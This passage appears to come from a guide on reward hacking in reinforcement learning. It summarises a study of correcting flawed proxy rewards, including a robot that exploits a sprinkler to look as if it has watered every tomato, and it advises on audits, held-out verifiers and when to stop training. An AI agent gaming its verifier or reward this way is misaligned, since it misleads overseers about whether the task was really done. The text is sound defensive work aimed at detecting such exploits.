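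Many corrections could fit the same choices, so the method favours small, targeted ones. If the proxy already ranked a pair correctly, training keeps the correction g close to zero on both attempts. If the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, training keeps g close to zero on the better attempt, so g mostly lowers the score of the worse one. This suits reward hacking, where the usual problem is that bad behaviour scores too highly. These restrictions weaken as the number of comparisons grows.

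Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. It matched or beat every alternative in all four environments by the end, usually with fewer comparisons, and still did so when the reference policy was random.

Residual reward modelling, one of the alternatives, kept failing in the tomato world. The robot should visit every tomato, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Residual reward modelling also learns a correction to the proxy, but it compares only the agent's own attempts, choosing the pairs on which an ensemble of three learned corrections differ most.

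In all these attempts, the robot went to the sprinkler. In some, it passed more tomatoes on the way, and the simulated person preferred those attempts, so the correction increased the reward along that route. The robot then had even less reason to explore the upper half of the grid, where the remaining tomatoes were. More comparisons did not help, because none included a better alternative. The reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes, but that was enough to show that the robot should not go to the sprinkler.

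Disagreement within an ensemble can direct attention to the wrong comparisons if every attempt has the same fault. In DoorKey, comparing two attempts in which the agent holds the key and idles gives no information about the value of reaching the goal. Including one recorded solution in the comparison would provide that information.

After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato world, an ensemble of reward functions learned from scratch still gave the robot a reward each time it entered a cell with a tomato, so the robot stayed at a single tomato. Learning from scratch discarded the useful information about the task that the original proxy, though flawed, already contained.

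A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, not people. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks and 6,241 in the pandemic task, which would be a lot of work for a person. A repaired reward can also become outdated. In the glucose task, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made performance worse.

### What to log

For every episode, the designer should record each verifier's verdict, the total reward from each component and each ensemble member, the episode's length and enough information to replay it. If the acceptance rate rises while the bonuses for the key and the door fall, for example, the agent may have found a way around the door. The designer should also record the verifier's code version, because correcting a verifier can lower the acceptance rate even when the agent hasn't changed.

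The most important addition is a regular audit of randomly chosen accepted episodes. If p is the share of all episodes that are accepted and x is the share of audited episodes that were wrongly accepted, the estimated rate of real success is p(1 − x). A designer should plot this estimate next to p.

When rewards are sparse, the designer can watch every rewarded episode early in training. An agent that receives 110 rewards in 10,000 episodes produces only 110 recordings to watch, and this is also the best time to find an exploit, before training has made it common. Once the verifier accepts thousands of episodes, the designer has to watch a sample instead.

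The size of that sample determines how small a change the designer can detect. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of episodes at one checkpoint and 90% at a later one, and the designer audits 100 accepted episodes each time. If 30 of the first 100 are wrong and 75 of the second, the estimated rate of real success has fallen from 35% to 22.5%. This drop is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The fall from 30% to 29.6% in the earlier example would be too small to detect with samples of this size.

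### What to hold out from training

Any measurement that affects the reward, including an audit, can become a target for the agent. Helff and colleagues removed the incentive to list names by training on the renaming verifier, but a designer who does this needs a different test to find the next shortcut. Audits used to correct the policy should therefore be separate from those used to measure it.

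A designer should therefore hold back:

- a second verifier from a different source, ideally one that uses different information
- some layouts or starting positions, including altered ones
- a random sample of audits that never enters the reward, the correction or the choice of reward function.

Using a held-out test to choose between many checkpoints gradually makes the test less reliable, as does searching over many reward functions. Keeping a final set of attempts that nobody examines until the end avoids this.

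### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop training is that audited success is falling while the verifier's acceptance rate rises. If audited success has only stopped improving, further training brings more risk than benefit. A sudden jump in the acceptance rate, especially with much shorter episodes, is a reason to pause and watch recordings, since it could be a real improvement or an exploit.

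After finding an exploit, the designer should correct the verifier and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread. Continuing from the latest checkpoint may not work in a sparse-reward task. If almost every episode now ends in the exploit, the corrected verifier will reject almost all of them, and the agent will get almost no reward while still having a strong habit of repeating the exploit.
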